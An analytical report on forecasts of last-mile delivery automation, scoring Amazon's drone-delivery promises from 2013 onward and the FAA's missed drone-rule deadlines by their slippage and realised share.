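# Failed forecasts of last-mile delivery automation and their lessons for robotics timelines

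## Delivery machines and how a forecast is scored

Last-mile delivery automation is the use of drones, wheeled robots and driverless vehicles to carry parcels and meals on the final leg of a delivery, from a local depot, shop or restaurant to the customer. In December 2013 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said on US television that drones might be delivering the company's parcels in four or five years. Consultancies and market analysts later published their own forecasts. In *Parcel delivery*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Joerss, Schröder and colleagues (2016) forecast that autonomous vehicles, including drones, would deliver 80 percent of parcels within about ten years.

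Many of those dates have now passed, so we can grade the forecasts. Companies and analysts are now attaching dates to claims about general-purpose robots, which are often humanoid and would do many kinds of physical work instead of one fixed task. Delivery machines are an earlier case of robots working among the public, and the accuracy of forecasts about their arrival has some bearing on how to read the newer claims.

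### Why the last mile attracts automation

Joerss and colleagues estimate that the last mile accounts for half or more of a parcel's total delivery cost in many cases, and that it costs about EUR 70 billion a year worldwide. A 2025 study of carriers and large shippers in Europe and North America by the consultancy BCG put the share at 50 to 60 percent. A lorry between two sorting centres carries a full load, so many parcels share the cost of the driver's pay. On a residential street, according to BCG, a carrier drops one or two parcels per stop, drives further between stops when deliveries are sparse, and sometimes fails to deliver.

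Labour's share of this is harder to establish. SmartRoutes' *Last-Mile Delivery Statistics* gives 50 to 60 percent of last-mile cost and GoBolt's *Last Mile Delivery Cost* gives roughly half, but both companies sell to the delivery trade. Locus' *Last-Mile Delivery Efficiency Benchmarks*, also from a vendor, reports that no research firm publishes a clean breakdown and instead uses US trucking, where driver pay is about 44 percent of operating cost. If "about half" is right, the driver accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the total cost of delivering a parcel.

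How much delivery machines could save depends on wages. Joerss and colleagues calculated that driverless vans would cut last-mile costs by 40 percent or more where labour costs about EUR 20 an hour, but that the advantage would vanish below EUR 10 to 12. The machines also compete with parcel lockers and pick-up shops. Carriers told BCG that dropping parcels there costs them 30 to 40 percent less than delivering to the door. That saving is similar in size and needs no robots, though many customers, especially in North America, still prefer delivery to the door.

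### The three machines

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a parcel or a meal. DroneXL's *Four delivery drones, one table* (2026) compiles specifications from filings with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the drones of Amazon, Zipline and Wing, a sister company of Google. Payload limits range from about 1 kg for Wing's smaller model to 3.6 kg for Zipline's, and each drone serves addresses within roughly 10 to 16 km of its base. Amazon's drone weighs 35 kg empty and lifts 2.3 kg. But Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026) gives Wing's larger model a radius of 12 miles (19 km), twice the distance in the filings. Even with these weight limits, more than 60 percent of the items that Amazon's customers buy most often are light and small enough to fly, according to Greenawalt (2026) in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US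 cities*.

None of these drones lands at the customer's home. Amazon's comes down to about 4 metres and drops the parcel. Wing's hovers at 7 metres and lowers it on a line, while Zipline's stays about 100 metres up and lowers a small pod that steers itself to the spot. The customer then picks the parcel up off the ground, so the home needs some open ground to deliver to. McKinsey's *Solving the “last-meter” challenge in drone delivery* describes the line as suitable for suburbs, small gardens and the roofs of terraced houses. Some operators, including the Chinese delivery platform Meituan, serve blocks of flats and offices by flying to a fixed docking station, and the customer walks to it.

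A sidewalk robot is a small, slow wheeled machine that uses pavements and crossings. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* describes a 2017 model that carries 9.1 kg at walking pace to customers up to 6 km away. Starship, the manufacturer, now says its robots generally work within two miles (about 3 km) of a shop. Newer designs are faster. In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), the US rival Serve Robotics gives a top speed of 18 km/h, a range of 77 km on one charge and room for four large pizzas. Restaurant staff load the robot, and the customer comes out to the kerb and unlocks the lid with a phone or a code. Remote workers help the robot at crossings or when it gets stuck, and somebody nearby has to fetch it if it breaks down or runs out of battery.

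A driverless delivery van is a road vehicle that carries many parcels at once. China has most of the examples. The vans in Nikkei Asia's *China races ahead in robovans even as autonomous delivery challenges remain* carry up to 500 kg each, and a larger model in iF Design's *Zelos Intelligent Delivery Vehicle and System* (2026) carries 1,800 kg and has a range of 170 km fully loaded. Xinhua's *Autonomous driving paves way for smarter logistics in China* (2025) describes three vans in Sichuan province that each hold 600 to 800 parcels and drive at 15 to 20 km/h to villages 10 to 30 km from the depot. When a van arrives, the manager of the village parcel station unlocks it with an app and unloads it. The Wire China reports that in Beijing, Meituan's riders sometimes meet the company's vehicles at a drop-off point and carry the orders to the door.

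The vans replace the driving, but people still do the rest. Nikkei Asia notes that the vans cannot sort parcels or leave them at a customer's door, and Browning (2026), in *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*, makes the same point about loading, unloading and handing over. Joerss and colleagues had a different vehicle in mind. Their "autonomous ground vehicle", or AGV, was a locker on wheels that would stop outside each house and let the customer take out the parcel with no employee present. A van that runs from a depot to a parcel station automates part of the last mile, but its success should not be scored as the arrival of the AGV.

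Companies must also pay the remote workers who supervise the machines, so the labour a machine saves depends largely on the supervision ratio, which is the number of machines one worker oversees at a time. Joerss and colleagues assumed one supervisor for about eight drones, or for eight to ten vans, and reported that developers of sidewalk robots believed one person could manage 50 to 100. At a ratio of one to one, a company pays a remote worker instead of a courier and also has to buy the robot.

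### Four stages of delivery

"Drones will deliver parcels by 2018" sounds like a claim about one event. It could refer to any of four, and they may be years apart:

- Demonstration. A company makes a delivery to show that it can, usually over a route, in weather and to a recipient of its own choosing.
- First customer delivery. Somebody who ordered goods receives them by machine. Once is enough.
- Routine service. Ordinary customers in a stated area can order delivery by machine on most days.
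- Material share. Machines make at least 1 percent of all the parcel or meal deliveries in the place that the forecast is about. Any threshold here is arbitrary, but 1 percent is low enough to be generous.

Amazon's US drone operation in August 2026 is an example of routine service. According to Greenawalt, customers at eligible addresses around eleven sites can choose drone delivery at checkout. Amazon Prime members pay $2.99 for it on orders under $50 and nothing on larger orders, while everyone else pays $4.99.

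Delivery machines can be in routine service and still be far from carrying a material share of parcels. China Daily reports that more than 450 drones in China carry close to four million parcels a year. A separate China Daily article reports that the country handled nearly 199 billion parcels in 2025, so these drones carried about one in every 50,000.

Each stage also has different requirements. A demonstration has to work only once. A routine service usually needs a regulator's permission and has to cope with edge cases, which are situations too rare or odd for the machine to handle reliably, though together they may be common. To win a material share, the machine must also be cheap enough to displace couriers in large numbers.

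### Slippage and realised share

Scoring starts by splitting a forecast into five parts: the event, the quantity, the date, the place, and any conditions that the forecaster attached. Few forecasts have all five. Two measures then cover most cases:

- Slippage = the date when the event happened − the date in the forecast
- Realised share = the actual quantity at the forecast date ÷ the forecast quantity

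If the event has not happened by December 2026, the slippage up to then is a minimum. A realised share of 100 percent means the forecast number was right, and a higher share means the forecaster was too cautious.

In an invented example, an analyst writes in 2014 that drones will be delivering parcels in a country called Norland by the end of 2018 and will carry 10 million parcels there in 2025. Events then go as follows.

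| Stage | When Norland reached it | Slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | End of 2015 | 3 years early |
| First customer delivery | End of 2018 | None |
| Routine service | End of 2022 | 4 years |
| Material share | Not by December 2026 | At least 8 years |

In 2025 Norland's drones carry 500,000 parcels, a realised share of 5 percent. The analyst can fairly cite the first customer delivery as evidence that the forecast came true to the month. A retailer that closed its van depots in 2018 because of the same forecast would disagree, since drones carry so small a share of the parcels.

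A condition protects a forecaster only if the forecaster left open whether it would hold. Joerss and colleagues limited their forecast to developed countries with high labour costs, so it would be wrong to mark them down for what happened elsewhere. They also wrote that regulation would have to change, but they predicted that it would do so within ten years, which makes the new rules part of the forecast.

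Forecasts can also be hard to score when something close to the forecast event happens but the event itself does not, as with the two kinds of van. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has run into this with the table of dated technology predictions he published in 2018. He was still grading them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the long tables, partly because few dates remained and partly because many technologies had gone in directions that nobody expected. Near misses of this kind do not count as the event, but they belong in the account of what happened.

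In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) scored forecasts of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected before 2000. More than half did not occur in time. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field, including transport. These results give a rough idea of what to expect from forecasts about delivery machines, which fit neither group neatly because they are vehicles that depend on software.

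### Vague wording

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are and found that imprecise phrasing can make a forecast difficult or impossible to judge afterwards. Dan Luu had the same problem in *futurist predictions* with Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders, whose general vision was uncannily accurate but whose timing was too vague to score.

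Some phrases in delivery forecasts make them hard to prove wrong. "Could reach a million by 2025" is compatible with any outcome, and "up to a million" is true even if the number is zero. "Will begin to replace couriers" comes true with the first customer delivery, although most readers will picture something much bigger.

This report scores a hedged forecast on its date and number as if the hedge were absent, and quotes the hedge beside the result. If the wording fits more than one stage, the earliest stage counts, and a range counts at whichever end is easier to meet. A statement with neither a date nor a number gets no score. Ignoring the hedge is a little hard on a careful analyst who wrote "could" and meant it, so a miss on a hedged forecast deserves less weight than a miss on an unhedged one. Exempting hedged forecasts would be worse, because anyone could then escape scoring by adding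 one word.

### Forecasts, targets and legal deadlines

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen. A company target is something a company intends to do itself, such as Amazon's plan to offer drone delivery in nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026 (Greenawalt). A legal deadline is a date by which a law requires someone, usually a regulator, to act.

This report counts a company's statement about its own future output as a target, even when it is phrased as a prediction. In 2025, for example, Will Zhao, an executive at the Chinese van maker Neolix, told Nikkei Asia that the company's fleet would grow from 10,000 vehicles to ten million within ten years. Neolix makes the vans and has a strong interest in people believing him.

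One reasonable objection to scoring targets at all is that managers may set them high on purpose, to motivate staff or attract investors, so missing one need not mean that anybody believed something false. Companies also use disclaimers to protect themselves legally. In its annual report, Serve Robotics lists "may", "could", "plan" and even "will" as signs of a forward-looking statement, and tells investors that "you should not rely on forward-looking statements as predictions of future events".

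People rely on company targets despite the legal notice attached to them, because they come from those who know the machine best. Journalists repeat the targets without the notice, and outside analysts may build market forecasts on them. Legal deadlines also shape targets, because a company that expects new rules in a certain year will plan its launch around that year. Forecasts, targets and legal deadlines all put a date on an event that can later be checked, so slippage can be measured the same way for each. But a missed forecast points to a mistaken belief, and a missed target to an overly ambitious plan. If a regulator misses a deadline, the machine may still have been ready on time.

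## Amazon's drone promises from 2013 to 2030

On 1 December 2013 the US television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview in which Jeff Bezos showed the reporter Charlie Rose small eight-rotor drones at Amazon. According to the programme's script, CBS News' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), Bezos said the drones could deliver within half an hour and carry up to five pounds (2.3 kg), enough for 86 percent of the items that Amazon delivered. He also said they could serve a radius of ten miles (16 km) around a warehouse and would fly themselves to a set of GPS coordinates.

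Rose asked whether "years" meant five or ten. Bezos ruled out anything before 2015, the earliest he thought the FAA could have rules ready, and said even that was probably a little optimistic. He added, "could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so."

Bezos also called the drones an R&D project and said he did not want anybody to think they were "just around the corner". He said the hard part would be building in enough redundancy and reliability that a drone could not land on somebody's head. Later accounts often omitted these caveats. Soper and Day (2022), in *‘Overpromised and underdelivered’*, a Bloomberg investigation of the drone programme, wrote that Bezos had "pledged to fill the skies" with drones, but the script contains no promise that broad.

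Bezos did not specify a country or quantity. The later end of his range gives a deadline of December 2018. His statement is classified here as a target, like all the Amazon dates that follow, because he was describing his own company's plans.

### The 2016 trial and the 2019 promise

Amazon made its first delivery to a customer on 7 December 2016, two years before that deadline. A drone carried a Fire TV streaming device and a bag of popcorn to a house near Cambridge, England, 13 minutes after the order. Levin and Soper reported in *Amazon makes drone-delivery history* that it flew in a zone the British authorities had authorised for test flights. The trial had only two customers, according to Reisinger's *Watch Amazon’s Prime Air Complete Its First Drone Delivery* (2016), and a person completed the safety checks before each take-off. Amazon planned to add dozens of customers and later hundreds,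 but the English operation closed a few years later, and Amazon did not open a regular service in Britain until 2026, in Darlington.

In June 2019 Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, unveiled a new drone in Las Vegas. iClarified's *Amazon Unveils New Prime Air Delivery Drone* (2019) quotes Amazon as expecting to be "delivering packages via drone to customers within months". *Amazon says drone deliveries coming 'within months'* (2019) took this to mean large-scale deliveries, while Levin (2019), in *Amazon Reveals Its Latest Delivery Drone Design*, wrote of test deliveries. Shortly after the announcement, the FAA said it was giving Amazon a one-year permit for limited testing, which did not allow deliveries.

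Soper and Day later traced the date to Wilke, who had told the drone team in a meeting that he wanted to announce that deliveries would begin by the end of 2019. Employees knew this was unrealistic, but people at the meeting said nobody dared to challenge him. On stage, he said deliveries would begin in "months" but gave no date.

Amazon had already made its first customer delivery in 2016, so Wilke's promise can only refer to routine service or a later stage. Amazon began drone deliveries in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas, in late December 2022, three years later than Wilke promised and four years after Bezos's deadline.

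This service probably wasn't routine from the first day. Daleo, in *Amazon Says Prime Air Has Completed Just 100 Drone Deliveries*, reported that by May 2023 the two towns together had received 100 deliveries, fewer than one a day. By August 2024, the flights were a regular part of life in College Station, according to Confino (2024) in *Amazon’s delivery drones are too loud for the residents*, and Amazon was asking the FAA to raise its limit there from 200 flights a day to 469. If routine service only started then, it came more than five and a half years after the date forecast in 2013.

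### Targets for 2023 and after

In January 2023 Amazon's internal target was 10,000 drone deliveries by the end of the year. By May it had made 100, a pace of about 250 a year. Newsio's *Amazon’s 100 drone deliveries puts Prime Air far behind Alphabet’s Wing* (2023) reports that the company laid off a significant number of its drone staff days after setting the target. Amazon said its goals had changed and pointed to the FAA. BGR quotes a spokesman as saying the phased process for expanding service areas was "taking longer than we anticipated".

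FAA restrictions held Amazon back. According to Daleo, the agency barred the drones from flying over people or roads, or beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where no pilot or observer on the ground can see them. But Daleo reports that the FAA imposed these limits because of crashes in Amazon's own tests, and that customers had shown surprisingly little demand. DroneUp, a Walmart partner, had completed 110,000 deliveries by then.

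Amazon (2023) next promised drone deliveries in a third US state, Italy and the UK by the end of 2024, along with a new drone, the MK30. The FAA approved the MK30 on schedule, in October 2024. Arizona was to be the third state, but Amazon left Lockeford, California, in the same month it announced the Arizona service, so Arizona would replace California rather than add a third state. The UK service started about 18 months late, and Italy still had no service in August 2026.

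Amazon gave its largest figure in November 2022, a month before its first US drone service opened. It wrote that its "definition of scale" was delivering 500 million packages a year by drone by the end of the decade, to tens of millions of customers, including in densely populated areas such as Boston, Atlanta and Seattle.

| Statement | Deadline | First customer delivery | Routine service | Volume |
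|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bezos, December 2013: "four, five years" | December 2018 | 2 years early in England, 4 years late in the US | At least 4 years late | No number given. Material share at least 8 years late |
| Wilke, June 2019: "within months" | End of 2019 | Already made in 2016 | 3 years late | No number given. Material share at least 7 years late |
| Internal target, January 2023 | End of 2023 | Already made | Just begun | 10,000 forecast, 100 by May |
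| Expansion abroad, 2023 | End of 2024 | Already made in the UK | UK about 18 months late, Italy not by August 2026 | No number given |
| Scale, November 2022 | End of 2030 | Already made | Already begun | 500 million a year forecast, still open |

Amazon's forecasts did not become more accurate as its drones improved. In 2013, Bezos allowed up to five years for drone delivery, which took nine. In 2019, Wilke presented a far better drone and allowed about seven months, but the company needed three and a half years. Amazon already had drones in service when it set its 2023 target, which was still about 40 times what the pace of the first months would have produced.

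### The service in 2026

In August 2026 Greenawalt reported that Amazon had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone so far that year and was making thousands of deliveries a day. The eleven US sites are spread over seven states, and each covers about 175 square miles, a little over half the area within Bezos's ten-mile radius. The five-pound payload is unchanged since 2013. Some orders arrive in the promised 30 minutes, but most take about 60.

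Drones still carry a tiny share of Amazon's packages. *Amazon isn't giving up on Jeff Bezos' drone deliveries dream* (Herrera, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm ShipMatrix that the company delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the US. If drones make 4,000 of those deliveries, their share is about 0.02 percent. A material share, as defined earlier, would be 200,000 a day. The share must be higher in the suburbs where customers can choose drone delivery, but Amazon does not publish that figure.

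Amazon plans to offer drone delivery in nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026, a sixfold increase that implies the service reached about 80 in August. In KSL's *Amazon set to expand drone delivery of lightweight packages*, an Associated Press story on the plan, the retail analyst Sucharita Kodali warns that many of the 500 may be small towns close together, and that launching in a town does not mean making meaningful sales there. Amazon would not tell the agency how many new sites it planned. The deadline has not passed, but one part of the expansion is already late. In April, FreightWaves' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says* (2026) forecast flights in Chicago's southern suburbs by early summer, but in August Amazon still listed Chicago as coming soon.

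The most important news since then is a crash on 20 November 2026, when a drone that had just delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, the drone lost a propeller, came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed and got caught in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut power to a house briefly to remove it. Amazon said nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating, and Gil (2026), in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*, reported that the National Transportation Safety Board had not decided whether to open its own inquiry.

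### What 500 million a year would take

Amazon has not published a forecast for its total in 2026. One million is a reasonable assumption: about half a million by mid-August, and then somewhat under 4,000 a day until the end of the year. To get from there to 500 million in 2030, the number of deliveries would have to grow by the same factor four times over:

(500 million ÷ 1 million)^(1/4) ≈ 4.7

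That means about 5 million deliveries in 2027, 22 million in 2028, 106 million in 2029 and 500 million in 2030. The yearly growth factor does not depend much on the starting point. It is 4.0 with 2 million deliveries in 2026 and 5.6 with half a million.

Amazon's drone deliveries have already grown faster than this, from a pace of about 250 a year in early 2023 to a million in 2026, or nearly 16-fold each year. That growth started from a base so small that a few more sites and a more permissive regulator could produce it, whereas growing from 100 million a year would take infrastructure on the scale of an industry. Each drone carries one package per flight, so 500 million packages a year means 1.37 million flights a day. If every drone made 50 flights a day, Amazon would need more than 27,000 drones flying every day. FreightWaves reports that the Chicago sites will have 12 to 20 drones each.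 At 20 drones per site, Amazon would need about 1,400 sites, or far larger fleets at fewer sites. In April 2026 it had just over 85 of the same-day warehouses it intends to use as launch points.

The wording of the goal has loosened. In an excerpt Amazon published from his 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the company expects to deliver half a billion packages by drone "by the end of this decade", without the word "annually". FreightWaves still read this as a yearly figure. If it is a running total, the goal is hardly easier to reach, because annual deliveries would still have to multiply by 4.4 every year from one million in 2026, with most of the total coming in the last year.

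Amazon's goal of delivering 500 million packages a year by drone equals about 7 percent of its current US volume. The goal is still theoretically possible, but Amazon's record on drone targets gives no reason to expect the company to meet it.

### What the 2013 demonstration left untested

CBS News' *Amazon unveils futuristic plan* reports that in 2013 Bezos showed drones on a tabletop and a video of one making a delivery. In the video, the drone picked up a yellow container at the end of a warehouse conveyor belt, flew across open countryside and set it down outside a house. This was good evidence that a small electric aircraft could lift a parcel, follow a route and release the parcel, but it gave little indication of how far along the project was. Soper and Day report that those drones could barely fly a mile and that gusts of wind tossed them around.

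By 2022, Amazon had put more than $2 billion and over 1,000 people into drone delivery, mostly to work on problems that one successful flight could not reveal. A video of such a flight shows the drone doing what the service will do but not the work that remains, so viewers can easily conclude that only the paperwork is left.

Reliability was the largest obstacle. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* flights without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A single successful flight is therefore almost no evidence of reliability, and showing by flight alone that fewer than one flight in 100,000 fails would take about 300,000 flights without a failure. Manufacturers also rely on engineering analysis and component tests, so they do not need to fly that many, but Amazon flew far fewer. It aimed for 2,500 test flights in 2021 and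 missed that target.

In four months of that year, five drones crashed at Amazon's test site in Oregon. In the worst crash, a motor stopped while the drone was switching from vertical to forward flight, and two safety functions failed. The drone fell about 160 feet (49 metres) and started a fire that burned 25 acres. Former employees told Soper and Day that managers had put speed before safety. Amazon denied this, saying that it expected such events in rigorous testing, that the flights had injured nobody and that every test complied with the regulations.

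Crashes have continued now that the drones serve customers. Herrera lists two drones that hit a crane in Arizona in autumn 2025, causing a fire, and one that came down in a garden in Darlington in July 2026. The Darlington crash and the Huntington Woods accident make at least two in 2026. Assuming a million deliveries, that is a low rate of about one crash per 500,000. At 500 million deliveries a year, the same rate would produce 1,000 crashes a year. The rate is a minimum because it includes only accidents the press reported.

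The Michigan crash is also awkward because Amazon said in 2019, according to Levin, that its drone had mastered the detection of utility wires and clotheslines. Investigators have not yet explained why a newer model hit a cable seven years later. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, had edge cases of this kind in mind in 2019 when he told Levin that he had many questions about whether Amazon had thought of all the conditions and could handle them.

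Dillow (2013), in *Amazon aims for drone delivery*, pointed out the day after the broadcast that US rules required operators to keep even small drones in sight. Amazon first received permission to fly beyond visual line of sight more than a decade later, in May 2024, after it had developed a system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. Navigation was also harder than Bezos's remark about coordinates suggested. In recent filings, Amazon told regulators that GPS signals degrade at low altitude.

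The drone also has to find a place to drop the parcel. One analyst who visited Amazon's drone laboratory told Herrera that it needs a clear radius of ten feet (3 metres), which is one reason the service keeps to the suburbs. Trees, landscaping and inflatable pools get in the way. Amazon's engineers had to write software that could tell a swimming pool from a driveway, but *Amazon Delivery Drone Drops Package Directly Into Customer's Swimming Pool* (Landymore, August 2026) describes a delivery in which the parcel still landed in the water.

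Amazon has made more progress with weather. The MK30 can fly in light rain and in winds above 20 mph (32 km/h), FreightWaves reports. But the range and payload that Bezos had announced also led the engineers to design a heavy aircraft. The model that Amazon was testing in 2021 weighed 85 pounds (39 kg), while Google's weighed about 11 pounds (5 kg). Antoine Deux, a former senior engineer, told Soper and Day that this was a vicious circle, because a heavier load requires a heavier drone, which requires more batteries.

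Viewers of a television segment could not judge how the drones would sound to people living under the flight path. In College Station, one resident compared the noise to a giant hive of bees. The city manager measured 47 to 61 decibels, at most about as loud as an office, but called his readings anecdotal. The mayor wrote to the FAA about the proposed increase in flights, and Amazon told residents it would not renew its lease. Amazon says the drones are no louder than an idling delivery truck and that each generation has been quieter, but IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) reported renewed noise complaints after the Michigan crash.

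Bezos gave no cost figure in 2013, and Kodali says Amazon is still working out the economics. The Associated Press suggests that saving money may not be the main purpose, since a drone carrying one package is unlikely to be cheaper per package than a full van. Amazon and Walmart hope instead that faster delivery will attract more orders, but this is also uncertain. Satish Jindel, president of ShipMatrix, told FreightWaves that more than 90 percent of customers do not need their package on the day it is due to arrive.

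### Regulators and staffing

Bezos foresaw the regulatory problem. Dillow quotes him as saying that the hardest challenge would be demonstrating safety to the FAA's standards, and reports that few people in aerospace expected the agency to meet the deadline Congress had set in 2012 for opening the airspace to small drones. Amazon was still badly prepared. Former employees told Herrera that the company at first treated the project as a technology problem and hired too few people who knew how to deal with regulators. The FAA's standard methods assumed a human pilot on board, so Amazon had to work out much of the safety case from scratch.

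In 2020 Amazon replaced Gur Kimchi, the software engineer who had led the programme since 2013, with David Carbon, a former Boeing executive. Some former employees say that Kimchi took safety seriously and gave people time to fix defects, and that Carbon pushed for speed. Others credit Carbon with discipline and with outsourcing manufacturing work, whereas Kimchi's team had wound the copper wire for its motors by hand. More than 200 people left in 2021, over twice as many as in 2020, and Herrera's sources say the departures stalled the project while Carbon rebuilt the team.

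Slow regulation explains only part of the delay. The FAA's rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight was still pending in late 2026, but for most of the period Amazon did not have an aircraft ready for approval. When it did, the FAA approved that aircraft, the MK30, in the year Amazon had planned.

### Late or wrong

In *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, Bishop (2026) presents the 2026 expansion as the 2013 vision coming true behind schedule. There is a good case for this, since Bezos said "it will work, and it will happen", and customers around eleven US sites can now order shampoo by drone. Other companies' drone deliveries are growing too. Walmart told Fortune (2026) in August that it was approaching 2 million drone deliveries in total, after announcing its first million in May.

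Sceptics have been wrong too. In April 2022 Soper and Day wrote that the FAA would not approve commercial drone deliveries for years, but Amazon began delivering to customers that December, under tight restrictions. One former employee told them that Kimchi had "overpromised and underdelivered", but doubted that the programme would exist if Kimchi had been less optimistic about timelines.

Bezos's forecast of a drone delivery service can fairly be called late. Amazon built the service he described, but it took four years longer than the five he had guessed, which is not an absurd delay for a new kind of aircraft. He was less accurate about the details, since the delivery radius is smaller and most orders take twice as long as he said. He never promised that drones would carry a large part of Amazon's parcels, although many people heard it that way. Amazon made that promise in 2022, and so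 far it has delivered about 0.2 percent of the annual number it promised.

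## US drone rules and their missed deadlines

Congress told the FAA to open US airspace to drones by 2015, which was also Bezos's earliest date for drone delivery. Seven deadlines set between 2012 and 2025 matter most for delivery, and the FAA missed all six that have passed.

### From the 2012 law to the small-drone rule

Congress (2012) ordered the FAA to write a national plan for drones. The FAA then had 18 months from submitting the plan to Congress to issue a final rule on small drones and a proposal covering the rest. It had to fully integrate drones into US airspace by 30 September 2015.

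The FAA's first deadline, for choosing six test sites, was 12 August 2012. Magnuson (2012) reported in *FAA misses first unmanned Aviation deadline* that the agency missed it five days after its acting head had said publicly that it would meet its goals. The FAA named the sites at the end of 2013.

By then the FAA had also fallen behind on the larger task of integrating drones into US airspace. In February 2014 Scovel (2014), the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), told Congress that the FAA had already determined it would miss the 2015 deadline. That June, the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014) found that the FAA had completed nine of the law's 17 drone provisions and had missed the deadlines for most of them. The auditors were uncertain "when and if" full integration would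 happen. The FAA's web page *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes the agency as working towards full integration.

The small-drone rule, known as Part 107, was due in August 2014 and came out in June 2016. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2025), generally prohibits flights beyond visual line of sight. Days after the 2015 deadline passed, an FAA spokesperson said the agency would have the rule out "next year", according to Vegetable Growers News' *Deadline for integrating unmanned aerial systems into U.S. commercial airspace passes* (2015). This forecast proved correct. The FAA had published a draft that February, so most of the remaining steps were familiar.

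### Part 108

The FAA began work on a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in 2021, and an advisory committee delivered its recommendations in March 2022. Two years later there was still no proposal, so Congress set a timetable. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives the dates. The law of 16 May 2024 gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal and 16 months after publication to issue a final rule. The FAA published the proposal, called Part 108, on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late.

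Congress set the deadline for the final rule by counting from the proposal's publication, so the late proposal pushed back that deadline too. If the proposal had been on time, the final rule would have been due on 16 January 2026. It is now due on 7 December 2026, so the FAA could meet the deadline and still be almost 11 months behind the original schedule.

In June 2025, an executive order set tighter deadlines, giving the FAA 30 days for the proposal and 240 days for the final rule (White House, 2025). The FAA missed the first deadline by a month and the second by at least ten months. In January 2026, it reopened public comments on two disputed parts of the proposal. The final text went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

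| Step | Deadline set by | Due | Completed | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sites | Congress, 2012 | August 2012 | December 2013 | 16 months |
| Small-drone rule | Congress, 2012 | August 2014 | June 2016 | 22 months |
| Full integration | Congress, 2012 | September 2015 | Not by December 2026 | At least 11 years |
| Part 108 proposal | Congress, 2024 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 months |
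| Part 108 proposal | White House, 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 | 1 month |
| Part 108 final rule | White House, 2025 | February 2026 | Not by 3 December 2026 | At least 10 months |
| Part 108 final rule | Congress, 2024 | 7 December 2026 | Under review on 3 December | Not yet due |

The FAA's deadlines have become shorter, from 43 months for drone integration in 2012 to 20 months for Part 108 in 2024 and eight months in 2025. The later tasks were narrower, and the FAA had already done some of the work, but its record of missed deadlines gave no reason to expect it to speed up that much.

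### What the missing rule costs

Without a waiver, somebody on the ground has to keep the drone in sight, which limits the area a site can serve. If a person can follow a small drone for one mile, which is generous, one observer at the base allows the drone to cover about 3 square miles. The ten-mile radius Bezos described covers about 314 square miles. An operator can extend the range by posting more observers along the route, but this adds labor costs.

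An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose every worker costs $30 an hour and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. Labour per delivery then comes to:

- $30 with one pilot and two observers for each drone ($90 ÷ 3)
- $10 with one pilot for each drone and no observers ($30 ÷ 3)
- $1.25 with one pilot for eight drones, the supervision ratio McKinsey assumed in 2016 ($30 ÷ 24).

Amazon charges customers without a Prime membership $4.99 for a drone delivery, so only the last arrangement leaves any money for the drone, the site and the electricity. The gap is smaller on busy routes, where one observer can watch several drones. But operators can get the full saving only if the FAA lets them fly drones out of sight and assign many drones to one pilot.

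Waivers also take time to get. An operator must explain to the FAA how its drones will detect and avoid other aircraft, and the agency decides case by case. The Department of Transportation itself calls the process cumbersome. In a 2023 review, GAO found that the FAA had no guidance clearly explaining how it reviewed the requests.

Under Part 108, operators with small fleets and lower-risk flights would apply for a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly, while larger operations would need a certificate. Manufacturers would test their drones against standards agreed by the industry, and the FAA would accept the results through a simplified process. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI, a trade association for makers and users of uncrewed vehicles, welcomes the split between permits and certificates because it ties the requirements to the risk of the flight.

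### Why the FAA was slow

Aviation rules assume that a pilot is on board and require that pilot to "see and avoid" other aircraft. In 2014 the inspector general's auditors found no mature technology that could do this automatically on a drone. They also worried about lost radio links. In August 2010 the US Navy had lost contact with a drone helicopter, which then flew into the restricted airspace around Washington, DC.

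By then, an advisory committee had worked on performance standards for more than nine years without reaching agreement. In 2013 a new committee with a narrower task took over and started with the large, high-flying drones that the military uses. This order made sense for the FAA because its existing drone traffic was mostly public and military, but it did little for companies that wanted to deliver parcels to homes.

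The FAA also badly underestimated demand. In 2014 it forecast about 7,500 active drones in the United States within five years. In 2025 it expected the commercial fleet alone to pass one million by the end of the year. Approving operators one at a time is reasonable for a few thousand aircraft, and the agency's drone research budget, $8.6 million in the 2014 financial year, also suited a fleet of that size.

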